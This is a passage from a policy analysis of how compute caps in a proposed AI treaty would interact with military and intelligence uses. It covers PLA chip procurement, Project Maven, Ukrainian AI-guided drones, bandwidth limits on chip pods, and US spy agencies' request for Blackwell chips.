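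CNAS estimates that China could buy the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s under the policy, counting purchases of a comparable AMD chip. That is more than twice the computing power of the chips it expects Chinese factories to make in 2026. At 40% of their top speed, these chips would perform about 10^28 FLOP in a year. That is ten times the highest ceiling among the treaty proposals, so a quota of this size could not prevent frontier-scale training.

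Sales have been far lower. The American official in charge of export controls told Congress in July 2026 that very few H200s had reached China, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. Each company's American license was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

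The delay was partly due to China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes how Beijing restricted imports to encourage companies to use domestic processors. Several large internet companies had nevertheless obtained about 10,000 H200s each. In November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping H200s and other licensed chips of that generation to China. The policy has therefore produced little evidence about what a country can do with H200s, though the chip's specifications clearly show that it can train large models.

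### What the Chinese military has asked for

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, publishes many of its equipment requests so that suppliers can bid. Several groups have searched these records for AI chips. The largest count comes from WireScreen, a company that sells information on Chinese businesses. Its *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) covers more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, of which more than 540 named a specific chip. The A100 appeared in 177 records, and the A800, a version made for China with slower links between chips, appeared in 70. The H100 appeared in 58 and the H800 in 17.

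Full-strength chips were more common in the records than their reduced versions, even though the United States banned the A100 and H100 from China in 2022. Military buyers may have found the capped chips inadequate. But the A800 was legal for only about a year, and a buyer of one or two servers would see little difference between the full-strength and reduced versions. A record may also describe a request that no supplier filled. WireScreen found failed tenders and shortages, along with purchases through shell companies.

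The purchases that other researchers describe in detail are mostly small. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026), by McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), summarizes their work on thousands of AI-related PLA documents from the previous three years. In May 2025, one laboratory asked for 16 H100s to help model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors, using a DeepSeek model with 70 billion weights and an Alibaba model with 32 billion. Sixteen H100s is also the most that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities. In July 2025, another unit asked for a server with H20s to run simulations.

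Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers*, citing Business Insider, describes three further requests for at least eight H20s to run the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. The capped H20 is more convenient for this job than the banned H100, because the model takes up 671 gigabytes at eight bits per parameter, and eight H20s have 768 gigabytes of memory while eight H100s have 640.

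Most of the work in the records is inference. McFaul and Bresnick found an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek-based system to translate, extract information, analyze flight paths and compare images. Other units wanted DeepSeek models to help command groups of unmanned vehicles, generate propaganda or practice cyberattacks. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published after an October 2025 DeepSeek release, counts dozens of procurement documents over six months seeking tools built on the company's models. Some military uses involve no language model. WireScreen cites a cyber unit that wanted A100-class servers to run a password-cracking program, which needs a lot of arithmetic but hardly any communication between chips.

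In a much larger contract in WireScreen's data, the National University of Defense Technology, a military university known for building supercomputers, ordered a 474-node cluster for about $55 million, or $116,000 per node. If each node had four A100s, which is only a guess, the cluster could repeat DeepSeek-V3's pre-training in about six months. It may well be for scientific calculation rather than AI training. Still, the order shows that at least one part of the Chinese military could afford a machine of roughly the size that a capped pool with a low ceiling would have to exclude.

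Other reviews support the general picture but not the numbers. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests from 2023 and 2024 for AI in command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting. A Reuters review of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records (Taipei Times, October 2025) found that the PLA and its affiliates continued to use and look for Nvidia chips. According to the version in BusinessWorld, Reuters could not establish whether they had bought the chips before the export ban. A patent also does not prove that anyone has built the system. All of this evidence comes from documents that China chose to make public, and a secret program to train a military model would probably not seek suppliers publicly.

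### Does the Chinese military need advanced chips?

McFaul and Bresnick quote Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, as saying that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of security concerns, and that China can build its military without them. Huang had a commercial interest in selling chips, but some evidence supports his view. Many of the PLA's requests require domestic technology. The Chinese company Zhipu reportedly trains language models on Huawei chips, and DeepSeek and Alibaba have promised to use more domestic chips for inference.

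McFaul and Bresnick disagree with Huang for two reasons. The PLA keeps asking for American chips, and it also benefits from chips it doesn't own by using models that Chinese companies trained on American hardware. If DeepSeek trains a better model, for example, the PLA can download it. CNAS adds that civilian firms with no reported state ownership made up almost three-quarters of the organizations that won more than one AI contract from the PLA.

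This second reason is a convincing argument for export controls, which are meant to slow all of China's AI development, but it supports the opposite conclusion about an exempted defense pool. McFaul and Bresnick write that, to their knowledge, commercial laboratories, not the Chinese government, develop the country's most capable models. The PLA has been getting its models from companies and running them on small numbers of chips, which a capped pool would permit. Under a treaty, those companies would also have to respect the ceiling on training, but so would their foreign competitors.

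The evidence that military units themselves need the fastest chips is weaker. McFaul and Bresnick say their documents do not show how many American chips the PLA uses. A unit's request for an H100 does not prove that its mission would fail with an H20. Armed forces everywhere prefer better equipment, and American spy agencies have asked for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. A fair test would run the same military task on both kinds of chip, but no such comparison has been published.

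### From export rules to a defense pool

The H20 is probably the most useful precedent for an exempted pool. A pool kept below 10^24 FLOP a year could contain about 80 H100s or about 530 H20s. The H20s would hold more than 170 copies of the 100-billion-weight model, compared with 26 on the H100s. They could also read about eight times as much data from memory each second, so they could serve many more analysts without having more arithmetic available for training. However, the agency would have to buy, house and power over six times as many chips, and someone would have to count them. The export rules never limited how many H20s one buyer could connect, so they did not test a limit on chip performance combined with a limit on chip numbers.

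The reduced-performance chips were also not a test of how a military manages with nothing else, because PLA units could look for uncapped chips through intermediaries or rent them by the hour. WireScreen describes a contract worth about $2.8 million for rented computing time, which would let military work run in a commercial data center. Civilian developers may have had better hardware too. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in Chinese models suggesting that developers had trained them on banned Blackwell chips. A model's good performance therefore does not prove that capped hardware was enough to train it.

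The caps were also mild, because the United States wanted to restrict China's computing while still letting Nvidia sell there. The H800 kept all of the H100's speed in AI arithmetic, and the H200's performance was not reduced at all. A treaty that had to rule out frontier-scale training would need stricter limits, and missions that an H800 could support might not be possible under them. The records include many inference tasks that should run on H20s, though reading intercepts in bulk would be slow and the larger simulations might be slower still.

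China's restrictions on the H200 show that it was reluctant to depend on foreign chips even when they were better than its own. A defense ministry would have stronger reasons to refuse capped chips made by a rival. It would presumably want to build its own capped chips, and the other parties would then have to verify the cap on a chip they had not designed.

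## Image and video analysis in Project Maven and in drones

The Chinese military requested H20s mostly to run language models, but armed forces had earlier adopted modern AI to find objects in pictures. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. This work is a difficult test for a capability cap because the models are so small that training them takes almost no computing by the standards of a treaty, but the video they analyze is far too large for a link limit designed around text.

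### What Maven does

The American company Palantir now sells Maven as a software product, the Maven Smart System. Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, reported a five-year contract to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American military operations. The Pentagon has since made it a program of record, giving it a lasting place in the budget. Newsbeast's *Πόλεμος με τη συμμετοχή της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, a Greek article relaying Reuters, also reports that oversight is moving from the agency for satellite imagery to the Pentagon's AI office. Adamowski (2026), in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*, reports that Poland signed a contract for Maven in November 2026. Udinmwen (2026), in *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch*, puts the price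 at $300 million.

Maven takes in data from satellites, drones, radar and other sensors, along with written intelligence reports. Vision models mark possible targets in the imagery, such as military vehicles, installations and weapons stores. Maven then combines the sources so that an officer can check, for instance, whether a vehicle in a satellite image matches a radar track or an agent's report. Newsbeast reports that people still approve any use of weapons.

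Language models are a later addition to Maven, which American forces used in Iran and Venezuela in 2026. There is little public evidence on what the models do. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, says that Maven makes language models "lethal and useful in the battlefield", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Alex Karp Touts Palantir's Maven System Citing American Successes In Iran War*. Karp was promoting his own product, and his remark doesn't show how a language model helps to choose a target. Presumably it reads reports, answers officers' questions and drafts lists of possible targets for them to rank.

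Object detectors need much less computing hardware than large language models. YOLOv8, a widely used open-source family of detectors, comes in sizes from about 3 million to 68 million weights. A language model with 100 billion weights is more than a thousand times larger than the biggest YOLOv8 detector. The detector and the language model are also separate parts, so the Pentagon can change one and keep the other, which matters now that it is replacing Anthropic's Claude in classified systems.

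Even the language model should fit under most caps. If 5,000 people each sent it 50 requests a day, with 10,000 tokens of reports to read and 500 tokens of answer to write per request, the 100-billion-weight model would need about 15 H100s running at 40% of their top speed. This assumes two operations per weight for each token. Busy hours and the slowness of generating text might multiply the number of chips by five, but a single pod of 128 would still be enough.

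### From labeled footage to a drone

Ukraine has published more than any other country about how its vision models get from the data center into a weapon. The fullest account is *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report from CSIS, a Washington think tank. It draws on dozens of interviews.

The process begins with people drawing boxes around objects in video. In 2022, a group of volunteers called Avengers, which later became part of the defense ministry, began labeling footage from roadside cameras. When the front stabilized, they had to start again with drone footage, because tanks look different from above. They wrote common labeling rules and built one large dataset and a separate test set that includes tanks under nets and in bushes. By March 2026, the ministry had millions of labeled images from tens of thousands of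 combat flights and was opening them to allies, according to The Star's *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026).

Training then takes place on computers the ministry controls. An official told UNITED24 Media that developers submit their code to a secure platform and get a trained model back, but cannot copy the footage. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* describes a similar service for companies building interceptors, with visual and thermal images of aircraft and drones. An exempted defense pool could work in much the same way, letting outside engineers apply their methods to secret data.

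CSIS found that Ukrainian developers deliberately train small models on small datasets. Small models run on cheap chips. Avengers found that several small, specialized models were much more accurate on drone footage than one comprehensive model. Small models are also quick to retrain when the enemy changes its camouflage or decoys. CSIS says developers retrain them frequently but gives no interval. The nearest figure comes from Zvook, a network of microphones that recognizes aircraft by their sound. Its engineers need about a week to collect enough recordings of a new weapon, then retrain the model and update every station remotely.

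The last step is to copy the model onto the drone. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a guidance module with a camera and a small computer. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target and flips a switch. One algorithm then tracks the target, another flies the aircraft, and a small neural network keeps correcting the target's outline. The module can lock onto targets up to 1,000 meters away and vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometers an hour, according to DroneXL (2026), and the drone completes the strike even if jamming cuts the radio link.

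Ukraine's Arms Monitor lists a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist's computer about the size of a bank card, among the components of one of the company's modules. Its maker puts its peak power draw at around 12 watts, compared with 700 for an H100. At best it performs about 300 billion 16-bit operations a second, less than 1/3,000 of the H100's rate. The smallest YOLOv8 model needs about 9 billion operations to process an image 640 pixels square, so the board could in theory handle some 30 images a second, and in practice far fewer. Halving the image's width and height cuts the work to a quarter. A larger model, however well trained, would run too slowly on hardware like this to be useful.

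Prices vary with what the seller includes. CSIS gives $50 to $100 for The Fourth Law's module, and DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) gives about $70. The Raspberry Pi 5 alone cost $60 at launch, so the cheapest modules may use something simpler. War Room (2025), the online journal of the US Army War College, quotes a Ukrainian volunteer leader who says that AI targeting can cost as little as $25 per drone. A complete drone with the module sells for 18,500 hryvnias, or about $450, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (2025).

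### Reported results

Operators told CSIS that small attack drones usually hit their target on only 10 to 15% of flights, or 30 to 50% with the best pilots. CSIS estimates that automatic guidance on the final approach raises the success rate to 70 to 80%, so that hitting a target takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. DroneXL reports preliminary figures from one brigade, whose success rate rose from 20% to 80%.

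These figures come from manufacturers and units that have reasons to favor the product. According to Defence Matters, The Fourth Law and its partner claim two to four times as many hits for about 10% more money, but nobody has published independent test data. A brigade that receives new equipment may also get better training, or use the equipment on easier targets.

Ukraine's government ran its own trials in September 2026. Each drone had to fly two kilometers and lock onto a moving, lightly armored vehicle from at least 500 meters, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. Six of the seven companies passed, according to OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026), an AI-generated summary. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale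 testing of drones* reports that successful AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since January. AI-guided strikes could still be a small share of all strikes. Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, takes that figure from a former defense minister, and it covers drones of every kind. Only 10,000 of the roughly 2 million drones Ukraine bought in 2024 were AI-guided.

The gain is large even if it is only half of what the manufacturers claim, and it comes from a computer that no proposed cap would affect. Greater autonomy might need more computing power. A drone that searched for its own targets would need a better model and a faster chip, though the chip would still have to be cheap enough to lose with the drone. Ukrainian experts interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expect operators to remain necessary for years, partly because a drone that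 flies 200 kilometers by itself could err on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians.

### What it costs to train a detector

As with language models, training takes about three times as many operations as running the model, in this case per image. Training usually makes many passes through the dataset. The table shows three cases, using YOLOv8's published operation counts and assuming 100 passes through the data. The large model works on images with twice the width and height. The last two rows assume that H100s run at 40% of their top speed.

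| | Small model for a drone | Medium model | Large model, sharper images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3 million | 26 million | 68 million |
| Labeled images | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
| Training FLOP | 2.6 × 10^17 | 2.4 × 10^19 | 3.1 × 10^21 |
| Time on one H100 | 11 minutes | 17 hours | 3 months |
| Time on a 128-chip pod | 5 seconds | 8 minutes | 17 hours |

One pod's yearly budget of 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP is enough to train the medium model about 67,000 times or the large one about 500 times. If 100 companies each retrained a medium model every day for a year, they would use a little over half of that budget. Vision training often runs below 40% efficiency because the chips wait while other processors read and decode the images, but this makes training take longer without increasing the number of operations.

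Larger general-purpose vision models may eventually outperform the specialized ones. Meta trained Segment Anything, a 2023 model that outlines any object in a picture, on 256 A100s for 68 hours. At 40% efficiency, that is about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, which the pod could perform in less than two days. An agency could use such a model to label footage and then train small drone models on the labeled footage.

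Ukraine's developers have to keep training their models, which counts against the simple view that armed forces only use models. A ministry that had to wait for a supplier's next release would lose targets in the meantime, so an inference-only chip would be a poor choice for this mission. But this training needs so little computing that it does not support the demand for frontier-scale machines.

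### Video and the link limit

A compressed high-definition video stream takes about 5 megabits a second. Scher and Thiergart's example limits the link to an entire pod of 128 H100s to one megabit a second, so the pod could not receive even one drone's video at full quality. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit of one megabyte (eight megabits) a second would allow one stream.

The pod's chips could process far more video than the one-megabit limit allows. Running the large detector from the table on 30 frames a second takes about 3 × 10^13 operations a second, so the pod has enough arithmetic capacity for about 1,600 streams. Those streams would total 8 gigabits a second, 8,000 times the limit. Decoding the video would probably reduce the number of streams, but by far less than a factor of 8,000.

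Real intelligence systems receive data on this scale. Delta, the Ukrainian military's shared battlefield map, takes in tens of terabytes of video, photographs, sound and text a day, according to CSIS. At 20 terabytes a day, one day's data would take five years to send over a one-megabit-per-second link. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* gives a lower volume, but even one terabyte a day averages 93 megabits a second.

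Analyzing all this would not take many chips. If the 20 terabytes were all video, they would equal about 370 continuous streams, which the large detector could process on about 30 H100s. Under a speed cap, the same work would take around 200 H20s, because vision models have few weights to read from memory and their speed depends mostly on arithmetic. Running several specialized detectors on the same footage would multiply the number of chips needed. A chip cap of 80 H100s, the tightest in the published proposals' range, would be enough to run two detectors on all the footage or more on selected footage.

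A ministry could also run the detector on a small computer on the drone or at its base and send only the results to the pod. At 50 bytes for an object's type, position and time, a one-megabit link would carry 2,500 detections a second, or two or three small pictures. Ukraine already sorts its footage because computing is scarce. Its streaming system, Vezha, prioritizes video with visible fighting or troop movements, and the team saves the most demanding analysis for blurred or high-altitude footage. But the pod would never receive anything the small model missed. An agency that wanted a larger model to search old footage for a newly discovered weapon would need to bring the original video into the pod.

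The link is also the obstacle to training a detector inside the pod. A million labeled images of 200 kilobytes each would take 18 days to enter at one megabit per second, and the medium model would then train in eight minutes. Once trained, the small model would take less than half a minute to send out, since it is about 3 megabytes at one byte per weight.

### Capping each direction separately

Limiting only what leaves a pod, the option that Scher and Thiergart mention, would let the video in while still blocking training across pods.

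The outgoing limit is tight but workable for analysis. If the pod reports 10 objects a second for each of 1,600 streams, at 50 bytes per object, it sends 800 kilobytes a second. That is over the one-megabit limit (125 kilobytes a second) but just under one megabyte a second. Reporting an object only when it appears, moves or disappears would reduce the traffic a lot. The original video can reach analysts' screens by another route, so the pod only needs to send the positions of the boxes to draw on top.

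Most internet connections send back a short acknowledgment for every packet or two that arrives. With 8 gigabits of video coming in each second, the acknowledgments alone would total about 20 megabytes a second, well over either limit. A ministry would therefore have to build its system from the start around methods that need no acknowledgment. Live video often uses such methods, and one-way data diodes require them.

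If forbidden training took the form of ordinary pre-training, fast incoming links would help by at most about a factor of two. When both directions are slow, pods average their gradients most efficiently if each sends about twice the size of the gradient, once while the sums accumulate and once while the results go around. With fast incoming links, each pod could send its gradient once, the network could copy it to all the others, and every pod could do the averaging itself. Sending an uncompressed gradient for Llama 3.1 405B would still take 75 days.

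Reinforcement learning is a more serious case. A thousand pods could generate attempts at a task and send the text to one central pod, which would adjust the weights. A cap on incoming data would do little to prevent this, because a pod training a 405-billion-weight model can process only about 21,000 tokens a second, or 44 kilobytes, which fits within even the one-megabit limit. The main constraint is again the limit on outgoing data, because the central pod must send its new weights back to the others. If it sends only small changes to the weights, that limit may not stop it. Separate caps would therefore make this kind of training little easier than it already is, and they would remove most of the conflict with video.

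### Chips inside weapons

Inspectors can at least count the computers in an exempted pool, because they are in buildings. The chips in drones are harder to count. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. They expect rules on data center computing to become verifiable in the same period.

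Drones are small, mobile and numerous, and armies hide them. Ukraine built about 2 million drones in 2024, and many exploded within weeks, so no inventory would stay accurate for long. The modules are smaller than a bar of soap and fit many kinds of aircraft, and boards like the Raspberry Pi are also sold to schools and hobbyists. Checking what a module can do might also show an opponent how to defeat it. CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies encrypt their onboard software because Russia can copy the hardware within weeks. An inspector who read that software would undo the protection.

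Leaving these chips out of an agreement on frontier training would weaken it very little. If each of the 10,000 AI-guided drones that Ukraine bought in 2024 had carried a Raspberry Pi 5, their combined arithmetic speed would have been about that of three H100s. All 2 million drones, equipped the same way, would have matched about 620 H100s, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in under two months. But the modules would cost $140 million at $70 each, while 620 H100s cost about $19 million at 2025 prices.

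They would also be nearly useless for training. Training a 100-billion-weight model needs 1.6 terabytes of memory, which would fill 200 boards with 8 gigabytes each, and the boards would have to exchange intermediate results through network ports thousands of times slower than the links between H100s. Aarne and Petrie similarly judge that small amounts of unregistered computing hardware of any kind would probably not prevent an agreement from governing the most powerful models.

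A blanket exemption for anything installed in a weapon would be riskier, because some vehicle computers are much stronger. Jetson Thor, a module that Nvidia sells for robots, has 128 gigabytes of memory and roughly a quarter of the H100's 16-bit speed by the company's specifications. Four thousand of them, officially for armored vehicles, would equal about 1,000 H100s. The exemption could instead cover only chips below, say, 5% of an H100's speed. That would include the Raspberry Pi and the Jetson Orin modules in some Ukrainian reconnaissance drones, but exclude Thor. It could also apply only while each chip is in a separate device, so that a ministry would have to declare any chips it connected in a data center.

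## The US spy agencies' request for the newest chips

American intelligence agencies have asked for some of the most expensive computers on sale, and the published reason is to run models that others have trained. Ukraine's drones also run models trained elsewhere, but they get good results from computers that cost less than $100. The agencies' request is the best public evidence that inference alone can require frontier hardware, and it counts against the view that a military that uses models without training them would lose little under a cap.

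### What the agencies asked for

In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced AI chips for the spy agencies. Part of the money is for data centers that can house Nvidia's Grace Blackwell, according to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, The Philadelphia Inquirer's reprint of the article. The agencies had not set aside enough money in earlier years to build such sites. Grace Blackwell joins a conventional processor to two Blackwell AI chips, and Nvidia sells it mainly in racks of 72 of these chips. A rack draws about 120 kilowatts, roughly twelve times as much as a server with eight H100s, and needs liquid cooling.

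As a result, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, could not test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks. They run most of their classified models on networks that Amazon operates for them and keeps physically separate from its commercial data centers. Amazon cannot quickly convert a commercial building to classified work, so the agencies would wait a long time even if they got the money immediately. The administration was shifting $800 million from other purposes to get some computing sooner. Analysts could meanwhile work on unclassified networks, but former officials warned that this might expose secrets.

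The story's sources are unnamed current and former officials. The White House declined to discuss the shortage and complained of "selectively sourced, unverified claims". Nobody has published the number of chips the agencies want. The money requested equals more than a ninth of the 2026 budget for the National Intelligence Program, which pays for most national spying, although the agencies might spend it over several years. Congress gave the program $78.1 billion for that year, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*.

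### What Congress has done since

Congress sets out what the agencies may do and how much they may spend in an authorization act, and provides the money in a separate appropriations act. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved its authorization bill for 2027 on July 20 and announced a significant increase in funding for frontier models in intelligence and cyber missions, but gave no amount. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reports that the unclassified text has no further details.

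The Senate Intelligence Committee considered its own bill on May 20. Its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) leaves the funding amounts to a classified annex. The report describes eleven provisions on AI, such as a rule that analysts label AI output used in lethal targeting, but none of them pays for the agencies' chips. An outsider cannot tell whether either committee agreed to the $9 billion.

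The requested money is held up by a larger budget dispute. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* summarizes a bill with nearly $1.1 trillion for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. In mid-November, after the midterm elections, Congress had not agreed on the total. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) warns of a growing risk that the Pentagon will spend the whole year under a continuing resolution, which holds spending near the previous year's level and normally rules out new programs.

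The authorization may be delayed too. Last year's bill passed the House attached to the annual defense authorization act, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Crawford Himes on House Passage of the FY26 Intelligence Authorization Act* (2025). Senator Tim Kaine expects this year's defense act and the spending bill to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. The $800 million may be all the new money the agencies get for some time. The Pentagon has separately requested a larger sum, $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

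### Why running a model can need the newest chips

Inference takes a lot of fast memory, since all the model's weights have to be in the fast memory attached to the chips, or the model runs very slowly. If a model uses 50 gigabytes of weights for each token and the computer reads them from a disk at 10 gigabytes a second, one token takes five seconds and a 500-token answer takes about 40 minutes.

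The chips must also store intermediate results for every token in every conversation, known as the key-value cache. Zhao and colleagues put its size at about 70 kilobytes per token in DeepSeek-V3 and 516 kilobytes in the largest Llama 3.1. A question about a long file can therefore take up many gigabytes of memory until the model finishes answering.

Recent models also generate much more text than their users see. A reasoning model often generates thousands of tokens working through a problem before it answers, and a model that searches files or tests software may run for hours. If an answer has 500 tokens and the reasoning behind it has 20,000, the chips generate about 40 times as many tokens as they would for the answer alone. The Times reported that new models use more computing than many experts had expected a year or two earlier, and this extra text is probably the main reason.

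The agencies' classified networks never connect to the public internet, so they cannot use other customers' idle chips as a commercial AI company's customers can. Each network needs its own copy of every model and enough chips for its busiest hour, even if most of those chips sit idle at night.

### A trillion weights on old and new chips

AI laboratories seldom publish the size of their best models, so this example is invented. The model has one trillion weights at 8 bits each, or one terabyte, and uses 50 billion of them for each token. It keeps 100 kilobytes of notes in memory per token. Each analyst gives it 100,000 tokens of intercepted messages, which require 10 gigabytes of notes, and it writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning in response.

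Thirteen H100s have enough memory for the weights, but H100s come in servers of eight, so the smallest practical group is 16. A Blackwell chip in one of Nvidia's racks has about 186 gigabytes of memory, which it can read at 8 terabytes a second. Six of these chips could hold the weights.

To add one token to every answer in progress, the chips must read nearly all their memory once. An H100 can read its full memory about 42 times a second and a Blackwell chip about 43 times, which sets the maximum speed for each user. The table is based on assumed prices of $500,000 for 16 H100s and $3.5 million for a rack. The rack price is a rough guess because Nvidia does not publish its prices. The last row spreads the hardware price over four years of constant use and leaves out electricity and buildings.

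| | 16 H100s | 64 H100s | 72-chip Blackwell rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total memory (terabytes) | 1.3 | 5.1 | 13.4 |
| Memory left after loading the weights (terabytes) | 0.3 | 4.1 | 12.4 |
| Analysts served at once | 28 | 412 | 1,240 |
| Tokens a second for each analyst | 42 | 42 | 43 |
| Tokens a second in total | 1,200 | 17,000 | 53,000 |
| Price | $0.5 million | $2 million | $3.5 million |
| Hardware cost per million tokens | $3.40 | $0.90 | $0.50 |

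When full, any of these machines would take about eight minutes to answer an analyst, but they differ in how many analysts they can serve at once. On 16 H100s, the model's weights take up more than three-quarters of the memory, leaving little room for the working data stored for each analyst. Tokens from the H100s cost nearly seven times as much as tokens from the rack.

Most of that disadvantage disappears if the agency spreads one copy of the model over 64 H100s. But an H100's fast links reach only the other chips in its server, and traffic between servers moves at about a ninth of the speed. The Blackwell rack has fast links among all 72 chips. Real H100s would therefore fall further short of the table's figures than the rack would, though good software can recover much of the loss. DeepSeek has served its models on groups of 320 H800s, despite their slower links.

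The newer chips have a clearer advantage when an answer is urgent. If only a few people are using the model, the chips have fewer notes to read, and speed depends on how fast they can together read the weights. The rack reads more than ten times as much per second as 16 H100s. In theory, a question that took six minutes on the H100s would take about 35 seconds on the rack, although delays in passing data between chips would reduce the gain.

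### Mythos on the previous generation

The NSA got around the shortage by using a different model, Anthropic's advanced Mythos. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Mythos runs more efficiently on the new chips but also runs on the previous generation. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorized the NSA to keep using it even though the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain threat. In May the government and Anthropic were finalizing a classified contract that would keep the model away from Americans' data. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon planned to stop using the company's models for classified work. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so its access presumably depends on the White House keeping the exception.

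Mythos casts doubt on whether the newest ChatGPT physically "requires" Grace Blackwell. Enough old chips can run a very large model, but they may lack suitable software. Blackwell chips, for instance, can calculate directly with 4-bit numbers, while an H100 must first convert them to a longer format. OpenAI may have designed its newest models around the 72-chip rack and seen little reason to maintain another version for a few government customers. An agency cannot easily write that version itself, because OpenAI keeps the design of its leading models secret.

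The agencies currently have unusually old equipment compared with other customers. But a treaty cap would apply to military and intelligence sites in every country, which would give suppliers a good commercial reason to adapt their models to capped chips.

"Less efficiently" could still mean at a much higher cost. In the example, the cost is two to seven times as high on H100s, depending on how the agency groups them, and nobody has published the figure for Mythos. An agency might gladly pay double, but at seven times the cost it would probably keep the best model for its most important questions and give the rest to a smaller one. That would be a real loss, though the agency would still have access to the best model.

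### A speed cap, a link limit and an inference-only chip

A limit on chip speed would conflict with the request more directly than the other possible caps. Blackwell chips do about 17 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as the H20, so any cap near the H20's level would exclude the chips the agencies want.

Nvidia could in principle make a Blackwell chip with its memory and links intact but its arithmetic slowed to the H20's speed. Like the H20, it would write tokens almost as fast as the full chip but read them more slowly. At full load, the rack in the example receives about 2.7 new requests a second. It must read 267,000 tokens a second and write 53,000, at 100 billion operations each, or about 4.4 × 10^14 operations a second for each chip. The slowed chip would manage about 1.2 × 10^14 in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% efficiency, so the agencies would need nearly four times as many for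 the same work. Restricting the chip to low-precision arithmetic would do much less harm, because inference already uses 8-bit or 4-bit numbers.

A bandwidth limit around a whole rack would barely affect the mission. The model fits easily inside the rack, so its weights and intermediate results never have to leave. Sending out all 53,000 tokens a second would take 107 kilobytes a second, just under the limit of one megabit (125 kilobytes) a second that Scher and Thiergart proposed. In practice, the reasoning can stay inside, and sending only the 500-token answers would take less than 3 kilobytes a second. Reasoning models can therefore meet a limit on outgoing data more easily than ordinary chatbots can.

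Incoming documents are the larger load, at about 530 kilobytes a second. That is more than four times the one-megabit limit but within the one-megabyte limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed. Limiting only outgoing data would avoid the problem, as it would for drone video.

The size of the pod is more delicate. If the treaty defined a pod as one eight-chip server, the trillion-weight model would not fit at 8 bits per weight, and agencies with H100s could not run it at all. Even the rack can hold only about 13 trillion weights at that precision, which would leave no memory for serving users. Negotiators would be under pressure to shrink the pods as chips got faster and to allow more memory in each pod as models grew. They could do both only if memory grew faster than arithmetic speed.

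An inference-only chip would meet every need described in the Times story, because the agencies want to run models that have already been trained. The chip would have to accept new models, though, because one with a single model's weights built permanently into its circuits would be out of date within months.

Without the link limit, the purchase would be large enough to alarm a treaty partner. If half of the $9 billion went on racks and the rest on buildings and power, the agencies could buy nearly 1,300 racks, or more than 90,000 chips. These could perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, three times the highest ceiling in the published proposals and about six times the estimate for Grok 4. Nothing in the published account suggests that the agencies plan to train a model with that much compute. But a rival could distinguish the site from a frontier-scale training cluster only by the slow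 links between the racks.

### Thousands of copies

Some people would object that a link limit restricts training but doesn't address the danger of an agency running many copies of a model at once. With those 1,300 racks, an agency could run 1.6 million copies of the example model, each writing about 30 words a second. Even if real equipment managed only a quarter of that, the agency would have the equivalent of 400,000 workers who never need rest, at a site inspectors may not enter.

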